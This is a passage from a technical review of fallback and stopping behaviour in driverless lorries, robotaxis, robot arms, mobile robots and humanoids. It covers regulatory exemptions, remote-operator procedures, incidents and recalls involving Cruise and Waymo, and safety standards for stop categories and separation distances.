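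FMCSA also pointed out that a beacon on the cab is further from approaching drivers than a triangle behind the trailer. If the triangle is 30 metres behind a 20-metre lorry, the difference is about 50 metres. A driver travelling at 30 m/s who can see each device from the same distance therefore sees the beacon about 1.7 seconds after the triangle. But a beacon can come on immediately, while a human driver has up to ten minutes to put out triangles.

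Aurora challenged the refusal in court. In October 2025 it received a three-month waiver and said it would drop the case, according to the CCJ trade press report *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company*. FMCSA renewed the waiver, and Aurora applied again for a five-year exemption. Garner-Bunch (2026) reports in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* that the agency granted the exemption in October 2026.

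| Objection in 2024 | Position by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| The design of the beacons was too vague | The conditions fix their colour, brightness and position, and require backup power |
| Nobody had shown that an ADS would switch them on | Aurora reported nearly 10 hours of use without a fault |
| There were no controls for monitoring safety | Operators must report certain crashes and file annual reports |
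| The beacons might be hard to see around curves | Aurora resubmitted the same two studies |
| Neither study included a lorry without a device | Aurora resubmitted the same two studies |

The new evidence came from the first waiver period. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for Exemption* (2026) reports Aurora's statement that 34 lorries had travelled over 500,000 miles, with no collisions while they were stopped with their beacons on. This is reasonable evidence that the beacons switch on reliably, but very weak evidence about collisions. If collisions occur at random, having none in ten hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every 3.3 hours.

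Lorries would need about 2,500 collision-free hours with beacons on to show that the collision rate is below 20 per million per minute, the invented figure used earlier for a car on the shoulder. At the waiver period's rate of beacon use, they would have to drive 125 million miles to accumulate those hours. Aurora expects to have thousands of lorries within five years, and 2,000 lorries, each driving as much as one of the first 34, would cover that distance in about a year. Comparing beacons with triangles would also require data on ordinary lorries.

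Cruz (2026) gives the terms of the exemption in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*. It runs until 7 October 2031, and other companies with Level 4 lorries can use it if they notify FMCSA and meet the conditions. The beacons must come on as soon as possible and within five minutes, compared with ten under the waiver. Five minutes is still a generous limit, because the computer only has to switch on a lamp. An association of owner-operator drivers opposed the exemption, arguing that the tests covered too few kinds of weather, lighting and road.

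FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026) required companies to report how often the beacons came on, for how long, on what type of road and why. Together with the crash reports, these figures could help designers estimate the risk per minute of standing still. However, companies could mark the information as confidential. The published total of ten hours does not show how many stops there were or how long each lasted, since it could represent 20 half-hour stops or 120 five-minute ones.

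### Looking after the people inside

Passengers need to know why the car has stopped, how long help will take and whether to stay inside. Whether they should stay inside depends on where the car is. On a hard shoulder they are usually safer behind the barrier, if they can get out on the side away from traffic. In a live motorway lane, getting out may be more dangerous than staying belted in.

One of the improvements from Kröger and Brettin's analysis was "smart" door locks. Such a lock might keep the traffic-side doors closed while a lorry passes, but it must never trap people in a burning car.

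Passengers can also help diagnose a problem, for example by reporting a burning smell that no sensor detects. The remote operator of a driverless lorry has nobody on board to report such things or to walk around the trailer and look for a damaged tyre.

### Stay, drive on, limp or tow

The next decision depends on where the vehicle stopped and why. Kröger and Brettin discuss the options for a remote operator, simplified here:

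| Stopping place | After a fault | After reaching the limits of the ODD or an unforeseen event |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | See whether the car can limp to the shoulder | Check immediately whether it can continue |
| Motorway shoulder | Rejoin traffic if possible; otherwise stay or limp to an exit | Rejoin traffic if conditions allow; otherwise stay or limp to an exit |
| Lane on another road | Move aside unless that adds risk | Move aside slowly unless that is too risky |
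| Edge of another road | Stay for now, then rejoin traffic or have someone collect the car | Stay for now, then rejoin traffic once the cause has gone |

The paper also includes a diagram of how risky each option is, but the risk levels are illustrative, not measured, and better data could change even their order, according to the paper. The diagram therefore can't be used to decide whether a particular car should stay on the shoulder or leave it.

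They write that returning a failed car to traffic appears less risky than leaving it on the shoulder or limping to an exit. This makes sense only if the fault has gone, for instance after a computer restart. If the motorway car still has a sensing range of only 100 metres, rejoining traffic at full speed would recreate the danger that made it stop.

Moving the stopped car has its own dangers. The operator may lose the connection halfway, a faulty car may swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who have seen it standing still may not expect it to set off. Accelerating to 30 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 15 seconds and 225 metres. On a clear shoulder, the car can build up speed before merging. If it stopped in a lane, a vehicle approaching at 30 m/s gains 225 metres on it in those 15 seconds, so the gap behind it must be at least that plus a safe following distance.

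Restarting from the shoulder is harder for a loaded lorry. If it accelerates at 0.3 m/s² (an invented figure), it needs 83 seconds and about a kilometre to reach 25 m/s. Few shoulders are reliably clear over that distance, so a lorry that is technically able to continue may have to wait for a gap in traffic or for the police to hold vehicles back.

To explore what can happen after a stop, Kröger and Brettin used "scenario trees". Each tree starts with a cause, such as a failed power supply, and branches at yes-or-no questions until it reaches an outcome. For the motorway car, the questions might be:

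1. Is the car clear of the traffic lanes?
2. Does the remote operator have a working connection?
3. Has the fault gone?
4. If not, can the car reach a safer place with what still works?

Four such questions allow up to 16 combinations, and ten allow 1,024, so the participants had to make many simplifying assumptions. They worked through five causes in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people. The trees can reveal situations missing from a design but cannot show how common those situations are, because the branches have no probabilities.

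In most cases, the car could begin its minimal risk manoeuvre safely and reach a stop. In some, it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or in conditions it was not designed for. Many branches ended with the car returning to the road temporarily, sometimes with a partly defective ADS. The rules on restarting barely address such returns.

### Who may restart the vehicle

Kröger and Brettin summarise four sets of rules:

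| Rules | Condition for leaving the minimal risk condition |
|---|---|
| ISO 23793-1 | A person must always interact with the system |
| EU | The ADS's self-checks, an operator, or both must confirm that the cause has gone |
| Germany | The remote operator checks the manoeuvre the ADS proposes and accepts it or picks another; if the car asks, the operator must suggest an alternative |
| Switzerland | The remote operator checks and accepts a proposed manoeuvre; if the ADS cannot move the car, only a driver on site may do so |

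The EU wording appears to let a car restart after its own checks, but ISO rules this out. A human check is most useful when the car cannot confirm that the cause of the stop has gone, as after a collision. It adds little if the car stopped for rain that has since ended, although someone may still need to judge whether rejoining fast traffic is worth the risk.

Under the Swiss rule, a car whose ADS cannot move it must wait for a driver to arrive, even if it is blocking a lane and its motor and steering still work. The rule prevents a remote operator from driving a damaged car over an unreliable connection. It also leaves the car in a dangerous place for longer, so a Swiss operator needs drivers stationed near its routes.

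The largest gap concerns partial faults. When the motorway car's sensing range falls to 100 metres, its maker could argue under the EU rules that it should slow down and drive on. But if the car has already stopped on the shoulder because of the fault, the rules, read literally, forbid it to leave while the fault remains, even to drive 500 metres to a safer place.

The same difficulty arises if the car has lost its backup power supply but still drives normally. Kröger and Brettin also found no rules for removing a vehicle whose fault cannot be fixed at the roadside. The EU leaves manufacturers to set out the post-stop operating procedures in their manuals.

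A requirement for partial faults could read: "While the fault remains, the ADS shall leave the stopping place only if the remote operator has approved the destination, the trip carries less risk than waiting, and the vehicle can still stop safely throughout the trip." This would allow a vehicle with reduced sensing range to make a short trip to an exit, but usually not a vehicle without backup power. The manufacturer would also need to set a maximum speed for each fault. It is hard to test whether a trip carries less risk than waiting without better estimates of both risks.

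### The remote operator's work

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes two ways a remote operator can help. In remote assistance, the operator gives the ADS information or advice, such as points to drive through, and the ADS still drives. In remote driving, the operator steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. A car whose ADS has failed completely cannot use remote assistance, because nothing on board could follow the advice.

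After a stop, the operator has to understand the situation inside and outside the car, check whether the cause of the stop is gone, plan a way back into traffic and watch the car once it starts moving again. Kröger and Brettin consider errors likely, at least until operators gain experience. An operator may have almost nothing to do for hours and then suddenly face an unfamiliar emergency.

The stranded car is also the operator's main source of information. If its damaged sensors miss a van on the shoulder, the ADS may propose a path through the van, and the operator may see nothing wrong on the screen. The operator's review adds much less protection when the operator and the ADS rely on the same bad data. A roadside camera or a call to a passenger provides a separate check.

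A car that has lost all power may be unable to report that it has stopped. The control centre should therefore treat unexpected silence as an alarm. This will cause false alarms wherever mobile coverage is poor, but a phone call or a road operator's camera can resolve many of them.

One operator may look after several vehicles. Suppose, as an invented example, that each car needs help once every ten hours, for ten minutes on average. An operator with 20 cars is then busy a third of the time. If calls arrive at random and vary in length, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of five minutes. If five operators share 100 cars, each has the same workload as before, but the average wait falls to about five seconds because at least one operator is nearly always free.

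That five-second average holds only while the cars stop independently of one another, so it does not by itself show that a maker's staffing is adequate. If a snowstorm stopped all 100 at once and each still needed ten minutes, the last five would wait more than three hours.

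## Incidents where the fallback failed or did harm

A fallback can fail because the engineers did not plan for the circumstance, the machine does not detect it, the specified response is wrong, or the machine carries out the right response badly. The main examples in this section involve driverless taxis in the United States, and in several of them nothing on the car was broken.

### The Cruise collision

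On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to an analysis that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent, the taxi had barely slowed when it hit her at about 19 mph (30 km/h). It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached just over 7 mph before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

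Exponent found that the software had classified the impact as a collision on the car's side. Pulling over is a sensible response to a side impact because it clears the lane, but any movement is dangerous when a person is under the car. The main failure was therefore that the software did not recognize what had happened. A left-side camera showed the woman's legs, but the software did not classify or track them.

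The specification was also too permissive. The software had been tracking a pedestrian just before the impact, and the car moved off without locating her. A stricter requirement might read: "If a person was within 5 metres before a collision and the ADS cannot locate that person afterwards, then the vehicle shall remain stationary until a human has checked." Under this requirement, the car would sometimes block a lane unnecessarily, which is the US car industry's objection to the UN rule on remaining stationary after a collision.

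Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay still after such a collision. It estimated that, with the old software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered about 5 million miles by then. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower. The higher rate therefore fits better, although a single event is weak evidence.

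California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October. The DMV said Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging at first. An account that ended at the car's first stop would have included the crash, which another driver started, but not the harm done by Cruise's fallback.

### The San Francisco power cut

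On 20 December 2025, a power cut shut off traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Many Waymo cars stopped at or near the affected junctions, and *When Stopping Fails* describes human drivers swerving around them.

Waymo had anticipated this situation. In a blog post a few days later, the company explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road for a reply.

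A rough calculation shows how this can happen. *When Stopping Fails* mentions a company with 70 remote operators on duty; the other figures here are invented. Suppose 800 cars each reach a dark signal every two minutes and request a check at one signal in four, and each check takes an operator one minute. Answering without delay would keep nearly 90 operators busy. With only 70, about 170 cars would be waiting for an operator at any moment. If the cars requested checks at one signal in eight, 47 operators would be enough.

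Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out more decisively. It also said it would revise its confirmation procedure, which dated from when the fleet was smaller, and promised better emergency planning and more training for first responders.

Asking for help was reasonable for one car, but the specification failed because it did not cover hundreds of cars asking at once and apparently had no adequate response to a late answer. A requirement for late answers could be: "If remote assistance has not replied within 10 seconds, then the ADS shall cross as at a four-way stop if the junction is clear, and otherwise move to the kerb." Checking the requirements for gaps would find this one only if the analysts had listed "no reply" as a condition.

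### The ambulance in Austin

In early March 2026, a Waymo car stopped in the road near a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and obstructed an ambulance. Three people died in the shooting and 14 went to hospital. *When Stopping Fails*, citing a report by the news outlet Axios, shows first responders steering the car out of the way by hand. It does not say how long the ambulance waited or whether the delay harmed any patient.

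The review classes the incident as a failure of perception and planning, which has at least two possible explanations. The software may not have recognised the ambulance, in which case the car needs better detection, or it may have recognised the ambulance and responded wrongly by staying where it was. Only with the car's own records could anyone determine which explanation is right.

Either way, a safety set that covers only collisions would classify the car as safe, because it was stationary and had hit nobody. The set also needs a condition on obstruction, such as "While an emergency vehicle needs the space that the automated vehicle occupies, the ADS shall clear that space within 10 seconds." But people may be running or lying in the road near a shooting, and the Cruise collision shows the danger of moving a car without first locating everyone around it. The requirement therefore needs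 an exception for when people are close to the car, and first responders need a quick way to move the car themselves.

### Cars that kept moving

Several recalls in 2026 followed incidents in which Waymo's cars kept moving when they should have stopped or stayed out of a closed lane. This was the opposite of the problem in the power cut. In the United States, a recall is a formal process for correcting a safety defect, and for these cars the correction is usually a software update.

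The first recall over closed freeway lanes covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, lists 13 times that vehicles entered roadworks in April and May. After a software update, cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks six times |
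| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16 June | Waymo begins updating the software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 6 November | Waymo makes another update to reduce the problem |
| 9 November | Three cars enter a coned-off closure |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
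| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall over closed lanes |

According to the first filing, the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, the filing suggests that some cars may not have recognised the roadworks, or that the software may have "inappropriately" given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards over avoiding the roadworks.

The June update addressed both. It improved the recognition of roadworks and gave them higher priority. It also made a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and let remote staff do more to help a car that has entered one. As with the catch-all rule, none of this helps if the software mistakes a closed lane for an open road.

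The second recall covers 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 incidents. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the three-car entry to 5 November, which would put it before the latest update. But the recall filing dates it to a few days after the update (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). If the filing's dates are right, the update did not prevent further entries.

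Eleven incidents in 40 days is about one every three and a half days. If the incidents were independent and the amount of freeway driving stayed the same, 11 days without one would be fairly good evidence that a new fix had some effect. Showing that the fix had cut the rate to a tenth would take about 109 days without one. The real figures would be higher because the incidents cluster, as when three cars entered the same closure.

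### The traffic break and California's ban

Shortly after the three cars entered the closure, another Waymo car tried to pass a police "traffic break" on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, often so crews can clear the road ahead. Rivers reports that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder to get past, until police blocked it. A human driver who had never seen a traffic break would probably stay behind the patrol car. The car needed either a rule for this situation or a general rule against overtaking police who are holding back traffic.

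California's restriction took effect on 11 November. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated entries into zones with workers and equipment, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The DMV also noted that the problem had returned after the restrictions and corrections that followed the 18 May incidents. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV announced the order six days after it took effect.

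The order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

Staying off freeways removes a whole class of roads from the ODD. Waymo can do this quickly, and outsiders can easily check that it has. It also protects freeway workers immediately, which a software fix of uncertain quality does not. But it leaves the recognition problem unsolved, and city streets have cones and closures too, though usually with slower traffic. Hogan also asks what a car should do if a police diversion leads onto a freeway it is not allowed to use. Obeying the officer would take the car outside its ODD.

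Waymo had already used this kind of remedy for floods. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on faster roads but might respond too weakly, slowing down without stopping. According to NHTSA, all affected cars had received an interim remedy by 20 April, with tighter weather limits and updated maps.

### Stopping correctly and leaving too soon

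Waymo filed another recall on the same day as the second closed-lane recall, this time over junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo had completed the software update on 6 November, before filing the recall.

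If the car moved off because it could no longer see the officer, it began the right response and ended it too early. The "until" operator used earlier for braking expresses what it should have done:

G (halt_signal → (stopped U go_signal))

The formula requires the car to be stopped whenever an officer signals a halt, and to stay stopped until the officer signals it to go, even if it loses sight of the officer. (A moving car also needs a few seconds to stop.) But the formula also requires that a go signal eventually comes, and an officer may walk away without giving one. A usable version would add a second way to release the car, such as a remote operator confirming that nobody is directing traffic any more.

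An earlier recall concerned a similar error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus and then proceeded while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The release condition here is easier to observe because the lights go off and the arm folds back. Even so, NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

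### The incidents in *When Stopping Fails*

*When Stopping Fails* tabulates publicly reported cases from 2022 to 2026 in 11 entries and assigns each to perception, planning, control or a combination of them. These labels show which part of the software needs work, but not which requirement was missing or wrong. The last column below is an inference from the review's short descriptions.

| Case | What happened | What probably failed |
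|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2022 | Police stopped a car driving at night without headlights, and it then moved forward briefly | It did not recognise that its lights were off, and it left the stop too soon |
| North Beach, San Francisco, 2023 | About ten robotaxis stopped together in traffic lanes and could not clear the road | The response did not allow for many cars stopping at once |
| Austin, severe weather | Several cars pulled over but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp | They carried out a reasonable response in bad places |
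| Emergency scenes, testimony from 2024 | Cars drove through the scenes and into fallen wires | They did not recognise the circumstance |
| Hollywood, 2025 | A delivery robot blocked a fire engine | It did not recognise the fire engine, or had no rule for making way |

The collection is less uniform than its title suggests. Five of the 11 entries come from a single legislative hearing in California, and some of those summarise a pattern of complaints instead of one event. One entry involves a delivery robot, not a car, and in several cases the vehicle kept moving. In its text, the review also attributes the harm in the Cruise collision to a sudden stop, but according to its table, the car dragged the pedestrian. This discrepancy matters for the remedy because staying stopped would have been safer.

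The review's main proposal is that cars should be able to take instructions from people at the scene. It cites a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to decide, in controlled tests with a limited set of standard gestures. Even at 97%, if each of Waymo's 4,488 recalled cars met one officer a week (an invented rate), the fleet would misread about 135 officers a week. The review also recommends that the software estimate how confident it is that it has read the gesture correctly and that the person has the authority to give it.

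The review proposes that cars check whether a manoeuvre is feasible, lawful and safe before obeying a spoken instruction like "pull over here". This is a good safeguard against impostors and misheard commands, but each check takes time that an ambulance crew may not have. The review also suggests using official data feeds on lane closures. These could have warned the cars in Phoenix, where the roadworks were planned in advance, but coverage is limited and a feed would not show a closure that police had just improvised. The review's other proposals include better remote assistance and remote driving. It also describes the lack of a central incident-reporting system as an obstacle to identifying the main weaknesses.

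The review describes its table as a small sample. The table relies on news coverage, official complaints and testimony, so a blocked ambulance in a large city is far more likely to appear than a car that stopped on a quiet street for 20 minutes. It also has no count of miles driven or of fallbacks that went well. The table can show that a type of failure exists, but not how often it happens or whether one company is better than another.

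### Crash rates for the same fleets

Crash statistics do give rates, and these look much better for the companies. Waymo claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers. These are the company's own figures, and they depend on how well its human benchmark matches the roads and conditions in which its cars drive. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re (Di Lillo et al., 2024) gives some support. It compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for human-driven cars.

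Shortly before the October 2023 collision, Cruise reported that over its first million driverless miles, its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers, based on a benchmark developed with university researchers. A million miles is far too few to reveal an error that does serious harm once every 10 million miles.

None of these comparisons includes obstruction. If a car blocks an ambulance without hitting anything, the crash rate does not include the incident, even if a patient in the delayed ambulance gets worse. Waymo's 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn were not included either. If another driver hits the stationary car, that crash can count.

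An average over all miles can also hide a poor record on a few of them. In an invented example, a fleet drives 2% of its miles on freeways, where its serious-crash rate is ten times its rate elsewhere. If the fleet has 95% fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark on other roads, it still has about 94% fewer overall. Waymo's crash record is therefore compatible with California's decision to ban it from freeways.

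To measure obstruction, companies would have to report how often their cars stop unexpectedly in a traffic lane, how long each stop lasts and how many miles the fleet drives. US regulators already required similar details from operators of driverless lorries under the warning-beacon waiver, so robotaxi companies could probably supply them too.

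## Fallback states for robot arms, mobile robots and humanoids

A stopped car may be in a bad place, but it stays upright and holds its position without power. A robot arm may be carrying a heavy part when it stops, and a two-legged robot falls over if its motors lose power. The right fallback state therefore depends on the machine's body and what it is doing.

### Three ways to stop a robot arm

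The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories. The last two columns of the table are inferences from how each stop works.

| Category | What happens | When it fits | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Motor power goes off at once | The controller or drives may be faulty, so controlled braking is unreliable | The gripper loses its hold, or the arm swings off its path while stopping |
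| 1 | The controller brakes the arm, then motor power goes off | Emergency stops of a fast or heavy arm whose controls still work | The arm locks while pressing someone against a fixture |
| 2 | The controller brakes the arm and power stays on | Short interruptions, such as a person walking past | A fault sets the arm moving again |

Most industrial arms have spring-loaded brakes that clamp the joints when power goes off, so the arm stays up, but it may still drop its load. If a suction gripper's pump shares the motors' power supply, a category 0 stop can release the part. A 10 kg part falling from 1.5 metres lands at 5.4 m/s. Designers can prevent such a drop by giving the gripper a separate supply or by using a gripper that a spring holds shut.

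If the arm has trapped someone against a fixture, none of the three stop categories helps, because they all leave the arm where it is. A powered arm could back away, but moving in the wrong direction would crush the person further. Retracing the last few centimetres of its path is usually the best guess, since that space was free a moment earlier. Rescuers also need a way to release the brakes by hand, with something supporting the arm so that it doesn't sink onto the person.

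A tool can also remain dangerous after the arm stops. A welding torch that stops against someone's sleeve keeps burning it, so the arm should withdraw the torch before stopping. A saw blade may coast for several seconds after a category 0 stop, while a category 1 stop can use the motor to brake it.

The main standard for these machines is ISO 10218, which has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2025 edition of the first part requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with a few in the 2011 edition. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, reports that the EU listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. A maker who follows a harmonised standard can presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

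The European text of ISO (2025) has separate clauses for normal, operational and emergency stops. Under EU machinery law, a normal stop ends with the power off. An operational stop may leave the power on, as in category 2, but the machine must then monitor that it is standing still. If the monitor detects movement, it can cut the power, so a category 0 stop backs up the category 2 stop. This backup works for an arm whose brakes hold it up without power.

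### How far away a person must be

An arm without a fence has to stop before anyone reaches it. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people, gave a formula for the distance this takes. ISO has since incorporated the specification into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s the time the robot then takes to stop, and B the distance it covers while stopping. C combines allowances for measurement errors and for a hand that reaches past the sensor before the sensor detects it.

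Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot moving at 1.0 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 s, a stopping time of 0.3 s, a stopping distance of 0.15 metres and allowances of 0.15 metres:

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.04 metres

The person's own walking accounts for 0.64 metres of this. A slower robot needs less room, mainly because it stops sooner and so gives the person less time to approach. If the robot always brakes at the same rate, the distances are:

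| Robot speed | Stopping time | Stopping distance | Minimum separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.15 m | 1.04 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.04 m | 0.64 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.075 s | 0.01 m | 0.46 m |

The robot can therefore slow down in steps as someone approaches and stop only if they come very close. A category 2 stop suits this because the arm can resume when the person leaves.

The formula resembles the one for safe following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, except that it does not assume the person will slow down. The result depends on the assumed walking speed. If someone ran toward the arm at 3 m/s, the required separation would be 1.6 metres, and a system that allowed only 1.04 metres would not stop the arm before the person reached it.

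### Mobile robots in corridors, lifts and on ramps

A wheeled warehouse robot usually makes a *protective stop* when its scanner detects someone in its path. On a level floor with nobody waiting to get past, this is about as safe as stopping a stamping press. On a ramp, the robot also needs brakes that hold without power. Rolling freely down a 5-degree slope, it would reach walking speed in about two seconds.

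A robot that stops in a corridor can block an escape route. In a corridor 1.8 metres wide, a robot 0.8 metres wide leaves a 1-metre gap if it stops against the wall, but only half a metre on each side if it stops in the middle, which is too narrow for a wheelchair. A requirement could read: "If the fire alarm sounds, then the robot shall move to the nearest marked parking place within 30 seconds, or else stop against a wall" (the time limit is invented). The robot should still give way to people, since a moving machine is a hazard in a crowd leaving a building.

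A robot that fails in a lift doorway puts the lift out of use, and one that fails inside may trap the people behind it. The simplest safeguard is that the robot should enter only if it passes its self-tests, the lift has room and nobody is already inside. The robot also needs a parking place on every floor, because lifts often stop running during a fire.

A robot's manufacturer cannot know where a building's escape routes are, so the American R15.08 standards for industrial mobile robots have separate parts for different parties. According to ANSI, the US standards body, one part is for the manufacturer, one covers adapting robots or fleets to a site, and a third, from 2026, is for the user.

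Robots that carry or support people need other fallback states. If a patient-lifting robot loses power, it should lower the patient onto a bed or chair, because dropping the patient is unacceptable and locking the joints would leave a frail person hanging in the air. Gravity supplies the energy for this, so a damped mechanism could do it even with a flat battery. A walking-support robot has to brake gradually while continuing to bear the person's weight. If its wheels lock, the person leaning on it may pitch forward, and if the wheels roll freely, the robot may roll out from under the person.

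ISO 10218 does not cover these machines because its scope excludes handling, lifting or transporting people (ISO, 2025). *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from an IEEE study group, likewise says that helping an elderly person out of bed is beyond the current standard for collaborative robots (Prather, Keller et al., 2025).

### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

A standing two-legged robot stays upright by constantly making small corrections, so it topples if it loses power. Prather and Keller's group reports that the average humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. If its centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 450 joules, three times the energy of the 10 kg part dropped from 1.5 metres. The group warns that a collapsed robot could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath.

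*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids by type. Falls onto a person were the most common (18 events), followed by blows from an arm or the torso (15). These counts cover only the recorded events and do not show how often humanoids fall.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens, August 2026) addresses certification by comparing a humanoid's work cell with an ordinary emergency stop, in which two monitored switches cut the power. The ordinary stop has a calculated rate of dangerous failures of 7.35×10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one in 136 million hours. The humanoid cell has certified sensors and a certified safety computer, but the last step is a radio request for the balancing software to keep the robot standing still. Nobody has a failure rate for that software, so there is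 none for the whole chain.

Stopping can make a humanoid fall. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step before it can stand still. Braking too hard can also tip it over.

The team tested a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres. The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. Adding the longest delays elsewhere in the chain gives the paper's worst case of about 1.1 seconds. That total includes only the normal radio delay, and it rises to nearly 1.3 seconds if the link fails and the robot waits for its 192-millisecond timeout. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 2 metres in that time, compared with 0.64 metres in the time the arm in the earlier example takes to stop.

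The researchers also cut the connection in four different ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

### Standing, kneeling, falling or keeping away

| Fallback | What must still work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | Power, sensors, motors and balancing software | Any later fault causes a fall |
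| Kneel or sit | The same, for a few seconds | Takes time and floor space, and may trap a foot or hand |
| Fall in a controlled way | Most joints and the falling software | May hit someone |
| Keep people at a distance | The fence, or sensors that detect people | The robot cannot work beside people |

Kneeling or sitting looks like the best default for a humanoid that can still balance. Once it is down, its weight rests on a broad base, so it can switch off and stay safe indefinitely. Standing is quicker and easier to resume from, so it suits short interruptions.

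The choice of fallback state also affects the stop category. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their standing halt to category 1, but the power stays on, which fits category 2. A robot that kneels and then cuts its power performs a category 1 stop. An emergency stop normally has to be category 0 or 1, so a humanoid whose only response is to stand still has no emergency stop in the usual sense.

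Digit, a humanoid for warehouses and factories, shows why the stopping function should be on the robot. *Built for the Real World*, by Digit's maker Agility Robotics, explains that the robot once used an external safety controller and fell when communication with the controller failed. Agility then put a dedicated safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over. The Digits that Agility had deployed up to then still worked behind barriers.

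Agility unveiled a fifth version of its humanoid in September 2026, designed to work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Agility's own description is more modest than "alongside", saying the robot is meant to share a space with people at a safe distance. With the G1's worst-case timing and the average humanoid's height, that distance could be about 3.6 metres, with 2 metres for the stop and 1.6 in case the robot fell towards the person.

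### Predicting whether a stop will work

A humanoid should ideally avoid states from which it cannot stop safely. The idea is the same as in the backup-controller methods for cars, but here the backup is standing still. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise such states during a task in which a G1 picked up an object, carried it and put it down. They took states from the task, simulated a stop from each, and labelled the state by whether the robot reached a stable stance without falling or hitting anything.

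In five new runs on the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the states from which a stop would fail. It also wrongly flagged 30% of the states from which a stop would work, so a robot that stopped at every warning would often interrupt its work unnecessarily.

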